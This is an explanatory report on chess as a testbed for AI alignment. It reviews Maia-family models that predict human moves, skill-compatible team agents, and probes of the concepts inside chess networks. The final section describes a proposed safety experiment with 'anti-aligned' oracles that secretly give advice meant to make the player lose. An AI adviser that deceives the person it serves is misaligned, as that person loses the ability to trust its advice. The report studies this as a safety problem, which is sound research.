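# Where board games fail as analogies for aligning advanced AI

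## Why researchers use board games to study alignment

Alignment research studies how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act as people want them to. Most of it concerns general-purpose systems, such as language models and the software agents that companies build on them. A smaller branch works with board games, mostly chess, where programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades. Researchers in this branch train programs to play the way people play, to anticipate people's mistakes, or to be good partners for much weaker players. A program trained for goals like these, and not only to win, is called a human-compatible game agent.

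Researchers use chess as a model system, much as geneticists use fruit flies. It is a simple, well-measured setting, and they hope that what they find there will hold in a harder one. That hope may be misplaced, because chess players agree on what counts as winning and have rules for every position, while the staff of a hospital ward have neither. Whether a finding from chess applies to the ward depends on which features of the game it relied on, so those features need to be defined.

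### Engines, ratings and policies

Two chess engines, programs that choose or evaluate moves, recur throughout the research. They are Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes the Stockfish of that time as searching a tree of possible moves and replies, then scoring the positions it reaches by rules that human experts wrote. The scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind showed that a machine could reach superhuman strength by playing against itself. Leela's neural network estimates how good a position is, and a search then explores possible continuations.

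A rating is a number that represents a player's strength, calculated from their results against other rated players. A win raises it a lot if the opponent was much stronger, but only a little if the opponent was much weaker. The best-known rating system is Elo. Lichess, the free website whose games most of this research uses, has a later system based on Elo called Glicko-2. In 2020 the mean rating there was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the human range at roughly 500 to 3000, though the figures vary with the players and the details of the system.

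A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. The networks of Monroe and colleagues have a policy output, which predicts the next move, and a value output, which predicts a win, a draw or a loss. The policy output learns strong moves if it is trained on games an engine played against itself, and the moves people make if it is trained on games between people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe this as changing the question from "What move should be played?" to "What move will a human at this skill level play?" They built a program called Maia to answer the second question. Monroe and colleagues report that its latest descendant predicts the exact human move 57.1% of the time.

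### Two senses of "alignment"

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg use "aligning" a program with people to mean bringing its choices close to the ones people make. The program's makers set aside ground truth, which is whether a choice is correct regardless of anyone's opinion. Chess researchers still use "alignment" this way. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on language models that play chess, has a section headed "Human-AI alignment in chess", and much of that section concerns programs that predict the moves of average players or of particular ones.

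Behavioural alignment means that a machine's choices match those people make in the same situation. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define it in much the same way and point out that it reveals little about a system's internal processes. For example, two sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order by different steps. Equal accuracy scores are also weak evidence of alignment, since a doctor and a diagnostic program may each be right nine times in ten but wrong about different patients. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, therefore compare the errors that two systems make on the same instances. Chess researchers mostly use move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model predicts the move the human played.

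Most writing on AI safety is about goal alignment, which in this report means that a machine pursues what the people it serves want. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes the problem as ensuring that the activities and goals of autonomous systems remain in line with human values. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, separates alignment with instructions, intentions, preferences and values, and only the last requires the machine to tell right from wrong. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) casts doubt on whether simple objectives could describe the task at all, because people hold several values that compete, change over time and depend on the context.

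A program can be aligned with how people behave without being aligned with what they want. Suppose a club player with a rating of 1500 asks a program for advice in a difficult position. Maia-2, an intermediate version of Maia, is designed to match human play at a chosen level, which, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) notes, includes the mistakes. If players at her level tend to lose a knight in this position, the model meets its objective by losing the knight, so its behavioural alignment is excellent even though its advice is terrible. Stockfish would suggest a move to help her win, perhaps one that neither she nor anyone at her club would have considered.

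Research comparing how models and people play chess interests people outside chess partly because of its connection to value alignment. Values are hard to define and measure, so researchers often compare what a model does with what people do instead, as Muttenthaler and colleagues observe. They also warn that matching behavior cannot show whether a model will stay aligned or only appears aligned under the narrow conditions of a test. Xu and colleagues are more hopeful, and present their measures of shared error as groundwork for a new approach to value alignment.

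### From Shannon's chess machine to Russell's genie

The idea of chess as a model system is as old as computer chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) conceded that a chess program might have no practical importance, but hoped it would act "as a wedge in attacking other problems of a similar nature". The paper gives four reasons for starting with chess. The first, which later writers came to worry about, is that chess is sharply defined, both in its allowed moves and in its final goal, checkmate. Second, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Third, people generally hold that playing it well takes thought, so a machine that played well would force them to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow their concept of thinking. Fourth, its discrete structure suits a digital computer.

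Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, began with checkers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then picks the legal move with the highest total. A better one periodically reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to match those that went with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers machine could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that their makers already lacked complete control of such machines.

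Wiener then turned to war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably leave no one alive, so the machine would have to learn from a war game, as officers do. If the game's rules for victory differ from what a country actually wants for itself, the machine may find a policy that wins "on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

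The argument requires both a wrong purpose and an action too fast or too final to correct. It also leaves the comparison with games partly intact. Wiener thought chess resembled war and business in one important way: nobody has a complete theory of any of them, so a player does better to study the record than to assume a perfect opponent. He believed Nelson won at sea by correctly judging how inexperienced his enemies were. A program that predicts human errors from millions of old games works on a similar principle.

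Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, took the opposite side in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), arguing that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This doesn't answer Wiener, because even if Samuel is right about the will of machines, a general who programmed the wrong victory conditions would still get a victory on points instead of the outcome he wanted.

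The current version of this point comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who quotes Wiener's sentence in an essay for OpenMind and calls the danger a failure of value alignment. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works in artificial settings such as Russell's example, the simulated Go board. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, but designers can write down in full what counts as winning. Outside the laboratory, Russell argues, there is very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine pursues the faulty version more effectively. The machine doesn't have to be conscious for this to happen, because people supply the objective themselves.

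### Why chess in particular

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess in 2020 to study a narrower problem than the ones Wiener and Russell warned about. In many fields, people will keep working beside machines that outperform them, because the transition is long, because regulations require human oversight, or because people like the work. They name medicine, law, hiring and lending as fields where the question of matching human decisions had begun to arise. In such fields, machines that approach problems very differently from people are hard to learn from and may be dangerous to follow. To study how to close the gap between the two approaches, they wanted a setting with three properties.

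Researchers use chess to study alignment for three reasons. First, chess AI had reached superhuman performance by 2005, so a program's own weakness does not limit which human players it can imitate. Second, chess has a large record of human decisions, each with its exact context. People played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the platforms store every position, every move and the time each move took. Third, the players in that record range from beginners to world champions, and a single rating scale reliably measures their skill. Monroe and colleagues still choose chess for similar reasons: engines are "decisively superhuman", often play unlike people, and remain opaque even to experts.

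All three criteria concern the strength of machines and the quality of data about people, not goals, rules or consequences. They are reasonable criteria for a study of behavioural alignment, which needs good records of what people do, but they mean that nobody chose chess for its resemblance to the situations Wiener and Russell had in mind.

### A game written out, and five properties

Writing a game down formally makes it easier to see what it has that other situations lack. Chess consists of a set of states *S*; a set *A*(*s*) of legal moves for each state *s*; a transition function *T*, which gives the state *T*(*s*, *a*) that follows move *a*; and a result *z* for each final state, which is 1 if White wins, ½ for a draw and 0 if Black wins. A state includes the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether castling and en passant captures are still available, and the counts that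 decide certain draws. Nothing else about the past affects which moves are legal or how the game can continue.

A policy π assigns to each legal move a probability π(*a* | *s*). If both players' policies are fixed, every state has an expected result *V*(*s*), and an engine that plays White looks for the move *a* that makes *V*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) as large as possible. A model of human play has a different task. It takes the position and a rating *r*, and estimates the probability of each move for a person of that strength. Over *N* recorded positions, with *a<sub>i</sub>* for the move the person played in position *s<sub>i</sub>* and *â<sub>i</sub>* for the move the model thinks most likely,

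move-matching accuracy = (number of positions in which *â<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>*) / *N*.

This formula does not include the result *z*, so one could compute the score for a game without knowing the game's purpose. Goal alignment, by contrast, concerns whether *z*, the number the machine tries to raise, represents what people want. In chess, the rules define *z*. This is the first of five ways board games differ from most of the settings where people hope to use advanced AI.

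A game has a *fixed and uncontested goal* when *z* stays the same throughout and everyone involved accepts it. White and Black want opposite results but agree on how to score them. By contrast, three sisters arranging care for their father may disagree over whether safety or independence comes first, and he may change his mind. Even when a game's goal is fixed, people may have other reasons for playing. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg recount that as engines grew stronger, they became less fun and less instructive to play against, and online platforms deliberately weakened them. Those users wanted an enjoyable and instructive game, which *z* does not measure.

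Rules are *complete* when *A* and *T* have a definite value in every state, so no one needs judgement to decide whether a move is allowed or what it does. A lease that forbids "excessive noise" is incomplete in this sense, because landlord and tenant can disagree about whether it forbids piano practice at nine in the evening.

Anyone can check the result of a board game quickly and easily. Parents who choose a school for their daughter, by contrast, may wait ten years to learn how it turned out, and will never see how she would have done at the other one. The final result of a chess game is certain, but to judge a move in the middle, researchers usually rely on an engine's estimate. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and they use past results to convert Stockfish's score into that chance. The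 estimate is very good, but it is a proxy for something harder to measure directly.

A *closed world* is a setting in which every possible state and action is listed in advance. The list can be too long to print, as in Go, as long as the rules generate all of it. The list of actions in chess is short, since every move in every game is one of 1,968 possible moves in standard computer notation. A setting can have complete rules without being a closed world. For example, an office can have an exact rule for every document in its filing system and still lose them all to a burst pipe.

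*Low stakes*, finally, means that the result changes little outside the game. A Lichess player who blunders loses some rating points and can start a new game, whereas a pharmacist who misreads a dose cannot undo the harm to the patient. Wiener's war game has all five properties as long as it stays an exercise. The points are agreed, the umpire's rules settle every case, and the officers can play it again. The damage in his example comes when someone uses the winning policy in a real war.

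## Experiments on predicting human chess moves

Most research on human-compatible chess programs builds on a 2020 experiment by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, working with Siddhartha Sen and Ashton Anderson. They trained AlphaZero's neural-network design on games between people instead of games the program had played against itself. Their program, Maia, predicted human moves better than any engine they tested, though several later programs have beaten its score. Researchers also concluded from Maia that looking ahead makes a program worse at predicting people's moves, but the newest work qualifies that conclusion.

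### Training and testing Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine separate networks to model different levels of skill, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They used Lichess games in which both players fell in the same band. Each network learned from 12 million games, which is enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman strength.

Each Maia network takes the current position and each player's last six moves, and gives a probability for every legal move. The most probable move is its prediction. AlphaZero uses such probabilities to guide a tree search, but Maia does not search. In tests, including the recent moves raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and leaving out the search raised it by 5 to 10 points.

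The test games came from December 2019, a month the researchers had kept out of training. For each band they drew 10,000 games, or about 500,000 positions. They left out the first ten plies of every game because many players have memorised their openings. They also left out games in which each player has a minute or less, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock, because people in a hurry often play to save time and may move almost at random. They filtered the training games for speed in the same way. These speed filters are sensible for a study of chess skill, but they mean the results don't show how well Maia predicts people under severe time pressure. A hospital trying to anticipate errors at the end of a night shift would care about the kind of decision the filters removed.

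On these positions, 15 versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and the best of eight versions of Leela matched 46%. The Maia models' peak accuracies ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%, and even the worst pairing, the 1900 model predicting players rated 1100, matched 46%. Each Maia model was most accurate on players close to the rating band it was trained on, usually one band higher, and steadily less accurate on players further away. This pattern matters more than the higher accuracy, because a program that predicted everyone slightly better than Stockfish would not model any particular kind of player.

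### Why a weakened engine does not play like a person

Chess websites that weakened their engines mostly did so by limiting how far ahead the engines search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this generally did not make Stockfish better at predicting weak players' moves. Every version, including the shallowest, matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor for players at almost any level, even though it plays far better than they do. Stopping Leela's training early also produces a weaker engine, but not one that matches weak players in particular. One intermediate version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

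This is because two weak players can have the same rating but make different mistakes. Stockfish limited to a search of five plies will not miss a capture within those five plies, but it accounts for later moves only through its general scoring rules. A club player may miss a capture on the next move because the piece has to go backwards, yet sense that her king will be in trouble much later.

Agreement between the models supports the same conclusion. Stockfish at depth 5 and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move in 47% of positions. The Maia models for ratings of 1100 and 1900 agreed in 65%, even though a player rated 800 points higher wins nearly every game. If Maia represents these players well, weak and strong human players choose the same move more often than weak and strong versions of Stockfish do.

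This argument doesn't require a fixed goal or complete rules, so it also applies to tasks like translation. If a language school degraded a translation program until it scored like a second-year student, the school would have no reason to expect the program to make a second-year student's mistakes.

### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether a player was about to make a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points by Stockfish's estimate. They used the roughly one-tenth of games that already had Stockfish evaluations and collected 182 million blunders for training. The test set had 9 million blunders and 9 million other moves, so random guessing would be right half the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given facts about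 the game, including the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's score for the position.

The network's 71.7% accuracy on the balanced test overstates how useful it would be during a game. Suppose one move in 20 is a blunder and the network is right 71.7% of the time on both blunders and other moves. In 1,000 moves, it would catch about 36 of the 50 blunders but raise about 269 false alarms, so only about 12% of its warnings would be correct.

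It was easier to predict whether people in general tend to blunder in a position. The researchers took positions that had come up more than ten times, mostly from the beginnings and ends of games, and had networks predict whether over a tenth of the players who faced each one had blundered. Their best network was right 76.9% of the time. They suggest that grouping many people's decisions removes some of the noise from individual choices.

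Blunder prediction, unlike move prediction, depends on chess having an engine that can evaluate moves. The researchers could predict moves from a record of what people played, but to predict blunders they also needed evaluations of some 450 million training moves, which Stockfish had already supplied. A researcher who wanted to predict bad hiring decisions could get a record of whom each firm hired, but would have no such engine to identify the mistakes.

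### Maia's successors

Because Maia uses nine separate networks for different rating levels, its predictions can be inconsistent from one level to the next. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that the models might predict that players at one level handle a position well, slightly better players get it badly wrong, and players at the next level get it right again. Real players improve more steadily, so a teaching tool built on such predictions would suggest strange ways to improve. Maia-2 uses a single network for all levels. It takes the ratings of both players, so its prediction can change with the strength of the opponent, which Maia ignored. The probability Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose consistently with the player's rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original models. On a test set of rapid games, Maia-2 correctly predicted 53.25% of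 moves, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia model.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, widened the idea of what a model of a player should predict. Their program, Allie, treats a game much as a language model treats text, with moves in place of words. Besides the next move, it predicts how long a person would think and whether they would resign. Zhang and colleagues call a program "human-aligned" if it behaves indistinguishably from a human player, which is a demanding form of behavioural alignment. Training makes the following sum as small as possible over all moves *i* in all games:

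−log *p*(*m<sub>i</sub>*) + (*t̂<sub>i</sub>* − *t<sub>i</sub>*)² + (*v̂<sub>i</sub>* − *v*)².

Here *p*(*m<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability the model gave to the move the person played, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time they took, and *v* is the result of the game (1 if White won, 0 for a draw, −1 if Black won). The hats mark the model's predictions. Resigning counts as one more possible move. On 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes, Allie matched 55.7% of the players' moves, compared with 51.6% for the Maia model closest to each player's rating and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI.

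These programs all predict a typical player at a given level, but two people with the same rating can play very differently. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model could identify players from a few of their games. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reviews attempts to predict individual players. One team continued Maia's training on a single player's games, which raised accuracy for that player by 4 to 5 points but required at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia often predicted better than the personalized version. A later system, Maia4All, starts its model of each new player from the profile of a prototype player and needs only about 20 games. Carlson's own experiments suggest that knowing who is playing helps most with weaker players, perhaps because they choose from a wider range of moves.

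Maia-3 represents the board as 64 squares and adjusts how it relates them to one another as the position changes. Monroe and colleagues tested it on Allie's blitz positions, where it scores 57.1% and Maia scores 51.6%, a gain of 5.5 points. The 52.9% from 2020 comes from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, ran several of the older models on shared test sets, so scores in the table below can be compared within a column but not across columns.

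| Human moves matched | Maia's benchmark, run by Siu and Istead | Maia-2's rapid games, run by Siu and Istead | Allie's blitz games, reported by Monroe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Leela network, no search | 43.1% | 40.8% | – |
| Maia (model nearest the player's rating) | 51.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 53.0% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| Allie, no search | 57.2% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | – | – | 55.9% |
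| Maia-3 | – | – | 57.1% |

The models rank in the same order in every column where they appear, although the gaps between them vary. Stronger engines have not become better at predicting human moves. The Leela network in the first row is from a newer and stronger generation than those McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested, but it still trails the original Maia by at least 8 points.

Monroe and colleagues doubt that predictions of weaker players' moves can become much more accurate. Accuracy at low and intermediate levels seems to level off at around 50%, which they attribute to the players' inconsistency. Weak play is otherwise simple to model, so a better network has little left to learn. Larger models still help with strong players, who are more consistent but whose reasons for moving are harder to capture. If this is right, the highest achievable accuracy is below 100%, and a score of 57%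 is closer to that maximum than it appears.

### When search helps

The finding that search hurts prediction no longer holds in general. Monroe and colleagues report that a method from 2022 predicted moves slightly better with a modified search, and one version of Allie searches without losing accuracy. It explores *N* = ⌊*c* · *t̂*⌋ continuations, where *t̂* is the time it predicts a person would spend on the move, *c* is a constant, and the brackets mean rounding down. It therefore searches a lot on difficult decisions and hardly at all on obvious recaptures. This version matched 55.9% of moves, against 55.7% without search, so searching hardly improved the predictions. Search was more useful for adjusting Allie's strength. Zhang and colleagues collected 7,483 live games with 2,412 people, and the skill gap between the searching version and its opponents averaged only 49 rating points.

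Carlson's program, Matilda, benefits far more from search, but only when predicting the moves of players near the top. It takes the 16 moves that a smaller version of Maia-3 rates most likely and has Stockfish score each of them. A small extra network, which has learned from human games how much weight to give these scores, then uses them to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

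Carlson's main measure is the average of −log *p* for the move the person played, the same quantity as the first term in Allie's formula. Across blitz and rapid games, Matilda reduced it by 22% for players rated above 3000, by 4% for those between 2800 and 2900, and by less than 1% for those between 2500 and 2800. Matilda has no engine scores for players below 2500, so the study gives no evidence about whether search helps predict ordinary players' moves.

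To check that the search caused the gain, Carlson trained two copies of the program on identical data from players above 2800, one with engine scores and one without. The copy without scores improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. The scores helped most where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the player chose the engine's top move instead. Where players chose a different move from the engine's, the scores made the predictions slightly worse. In Go, search improved a version of the program's predictions for professionals but not for amateurs. The gain was about as large for professionals in 2014 and 2015, before AlphaGo changed how they studied, so it can't be explained simply by professionals repeating moves learned from machines.

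Matilda has a single author, others have not yet tested it widely, and its result for ratings above 3000 comes from 105 players. Even so, that result fits well with the one from 2020. A search finds which moves work, which helps predict players who can find those moves themselves but may mislead about players who can't. The search that lowered accuracy in 2020 was an ordinary tree search, tested with models of players rated between 1100 and 1900. The method from 2022 and Allie both modified the search and lost no accuracy, so whether search lowers accuracy may depend on how a program searches as well as on whose moves it predicts.

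Carlson also found a problem with the Lichess data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the games as almost entirely genuine human games, which seems right for club players. Above a rating of 3000, however, between 76% and 98% of the raw data came from declared engine accounts or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. If Carlson had not removed this data, a model of elite human play would have learned mostly from machines. The same problem may arise wherever people hand part of their work to AI systems, and a company's files will rarely show which parts AI produced as clearly as Lichess labels its engine accounts.

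### Human concepts inside a chess network

Move-matching compares only a network's outputs. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Using positions labelled by experts, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect six concepts from this activity. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). In the early layers, the best probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%.

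Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's later layers, which drive its strong play, diverge from human thinking. They also tested 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting back row so that memorised openings are useless. The accuracy of probes trained on standard chess fell again on these positions. With the best method, it dropped from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts. The researchers take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns without learning the ideas behind them.

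Lomasov and colleagues compared four layers of one network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones, so they have not shown that networks become less human as they improve. The last layers have to produce a move, and a network could drop the information about who controls the centre once earlier layers have used it. The fall on Chess960 may also come partly from the probes, which were trained only on standard positions.

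The result may not apply to Maia either, because the network studied had learned to play well, not to imitate people. Monroe and colleagues looked inside an earlier version of Maia-3 and found features that correspond to familiar tactics, such as forks and pins. But they call this work preliminary, and they chose the two middle layers they examined partly because these seemed the easiest to interpret. Nobody has yet run the same probes on both a network that imitates people and one that plays to win, which would be the natural way to find out whether imitation preserves human concepts.

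### What a correct prediction leaves open

The experiments show that a program can predict the chess moves of people at a given skill level much better than an engine can. The result has held up across several research groups, different network designs, and both blitz and rapid games. The method requires a very large record of decisions, a reliable measure of skill, and a small set of possible actions. It doesn't require an agreed goal, so it could in principle work where people disagree about what they want, if good enough records existed.

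For the same reason, none of these scores can show whether a program serves anyone's goal. Monroe and colleagues argue from their results that human compatibility and strong performance need not be opposing goals. One design did well at both, but in two separate networks, neither of which involved a tradeoff between predicting a person's move and finding a better one. One network learned from games between people and became Maia-3. The other learned from Leela's games against itself and helped Leela defeat Stockfish in tournaments.

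A program that helps people has to make that choice constantly. In chess, its designers can tell a player's errors from her aims because they know she is trying to win. Elsewhere, they may have to infer both from the same behaviour. A good coach can predict a pupil's next move and also knows which moves to discourage, but Maia is trained only to predict.

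## Experiments with weaker partners and unreliable advisers

A strong program can use predictions of a weak player's moves to choose its own. Researchers have built chess programs that do this for a weaker teammate, and these programs are better teammates than a much stronger engine. But the weaker teammates were also programs, and both members of a team were always playing to win. Researchers have also studied advisers who may secretly be trying to make the player lose. The evidence on such advisers consists of a theoretical proposal, two games with human players, and larger experiments that leave out either people or chess.

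### Chess in teams

Chess players often take a move that an engine recommends and then can't find the move meant to follow it. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tried to build strong programs whose moves weaker players could follow up. They call a program skill-compatible if it performs well with a much weaker partner. To measure this, they paired a strong agent (the senior) with a weak one (the junior) and had the pair play against another such pair. The junior was usually the Maia model of players rated 1100, who are at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing senior was a version of Leela that the researchers rated at about 3050.

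Hamade and colleagues used two formats. In "stochastic tag team", a fair coin decides before every move which partner will make it, and the partners cannot consult each other. The senior must therefore be ready for the junior to take over at any moment, which they compare to a self-driving car handing control to its driver. In "hand and brain", a variant popular with grandmasters, one partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the other (the hand) chooses a move with it. The senior was always the brain and Maia was always the hand. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks inferior moves that suit his partner better.

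Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of senior. One of them, the tree agent, adds search to Maia. It explores future positions using only Maia's estimates of what players will do and who will win, so it has no superhuman component.

The expector agent uses Leela to judge positions and Maia to predict the juniors. In the tag-team format it looks two moves ahead, to the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. A senior or a junior might make each of these, which gives four equally likely cases *s*. The agent picks the move *m* with the highest average chance of winning,

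¼ Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *w*(*m*, *s*),

where *w*(*m*, *s*) is the chance of winning after *m* if case *s* occurs. In hand and brain, it names the piece that gives the best average result over the moves Maia might make with it.

The attuned agent is Leela with extra training on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. It has no explicit instructions about its partner and learns from the results what tends to happen when Maia makes some of the decisions.

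The table shows each agent's score against Leela, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. In the two team columns, the agent and Leela each had a Maia partner, so a score above 50% means the agent's team beat Leela's. Two entries are ranges because two tables in the study give slightly different results for hand and brain.

| Senior agent | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
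|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents lose badly to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when both sides have a weak partner. Similarity between a weaker senior and its weak junior does not explain these wins, because Maia (last row) is as similar to its partner as a senior can be, and its teams lost heavily.

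### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

The agents win partly by leaving positions that their partner can handle. Suppose a senior in the tag-team format has two good moves. After the first, the team has an 80% chance of winning if the senior also makes the team's next move, but only 40% if the junior does, because only one continuation is good and the junior usually misses it. After the second, the chances are 70% and 62%. Leela would choose the first move. But a fair coin decides who moves next, so the team's average chance of winning is 60% after the first move and 66% after the second, and the expector would choose the second.

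The recorded games are consistent with this. On average, each of the expector's own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, a difference of 0.21. But the expector's junior lost 3.37 points per move and Leela's junior lost 4.21, a difference of 0.84, although the two juniors were copies of the same program.

That difference between the juniors could arise because the expector helps its own junior or because it tricks the opponents' junior into mistakes. Hamade and colleagues built one version that could only trick and another that could only help. The tricking version scored 62.5% against Leela's team, and the helping version scored 57%. They suspect that tricking is easier because the opponents' junior may move next, whereas a helping senior has to plan past the opponents' reply.

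The 57% result is the better guide to what skill-compatible machines could offer outside games. A program that assists a nurse has no opponent to confuse, so anything it achieves must come from helping. The helping version still beat Leela's team by more than chance would explain, but its advantage was less than half the expector's.

The tree agent's 60% in hand and brain is weaker evidence that it helped its partner than it looks. Hamade and colleagues compared each move its team played with the move Maia would have chosen without a brain, and found that the tree agent's guidance made its own hand play slightly worse but hurt the opponents' play more. When the tree agent's choice of piece led its hand to switch to the move the agent wanted, the opponents lost 4.8 points on average with their next move, against 3.8 when Leela did the same. The team won, but a pupil coached by this agent would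 not have played better chess.

### Unfamiliar partners

The agents also depend on a good model of the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the 1100-rated junior with the Maia model of players rated 1900, the expector's tag-team score fell from 66.5% to 53% and the tree agent's from 56.5% to 41.5%. In hand and brain, the attuned agent's score fell to 37.5%. Agents built for the stronger junior coped better with the weaker one and always beat Leela's team, though sometimes narrowly. The researchers attribute this difference to traps. Agents built for weak juniors play inferior moves to set them, and these moves backfire when a better player avoids the trap.

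The expector could win using a model of a typical player when its partner resembled that player. Hamade and colleagues paired it with 23 models, each imitating a particular Lichess player, and gave it only the general Maia model closest to that player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23 partners.

The expector built for Maia failed with a different kind of partner. The researchers weakened Stockfish until it was about as strong as the 1100-rated Maia and made it the junior. The expector built for Maia scored 44%, while one built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. As with Maia's predictions, matching a partner's strength was not enough, and the agent also had to account for which mistakes that partner makes.

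### From Maia to people

All the juniors in these experiments were programs. Maia imitates people imperfectly, so an agent could exploit habits of Maia's that people don't share, or overlook human habits that Maia lacks. A human partner might also get better at following the senior's ideas over an evening, or become discouraged and play worse, while Maia stays the same. Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as the natural next step.

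In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) later did pair people with a program in hand and brain, but to study how they switched roles. They recruited 21 members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200. Each played a full game with Maia, set to a strength of 1500, and chose before every turn whether to be the hand or the brain. The players mostly kept the role they had. The moves after a switch tended to be worse, perhaps because people switched when the position was difficult. In interviews, many said that naming the piece gave them more control than making the move. An experiment with two programs could not have uncovered this, and it matters for designers who want people to feel in charge. But nobody in the study played with Leela or with a skill-compatible agent, so it can't show whether people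 would benefit from a skill-compatible partner.

The idea has some support outside chess. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) found that, in a simple coordination task with 300 recruited workers, agents worked better with people when they were designed to account for what people believed the agents intended.

Even a successful test with people would not show why the weaker partner should make any moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates augmentation, where a person does better with a machine than without it, from synergy, where the team also beats the machine working alone. Nargund and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human–AI teams often did worse than the better of the two alone. Hamade and colleagues compared teams only with other teams. Leela alone would almost certainly beat any side that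 gives half its moves to a player rated 1100, so skill-compatibility helps here because the rules require the weak partner to take part. The same holds where a law or a patient's wishes require a person to make the decision. Without such a requirement, an employer who cares only about results might remove the person.

### A chess adviser that may want you to lose

Teammates in these experiments all want to win, and know that their partners do too. A person who takes advice from a very capable AI system may not know whether it shares their goals. One proposed precaution is to build the system as an "oracle", which can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. But people who act on those messages can still be harmed if the oracle has different goals from theirs.

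Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed studying this problem with two chess oracles, both far stronger than the player they advise. A friendly oracle gives advice meant to help the player win, and an anti-aligned one gives advice meant to make the player lose. The player gets one at random for the whole game and knows the odds, but not which oracle it is. Anti-aligned oracles are common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. The experiment would test whether the player can do better than ignoring it.

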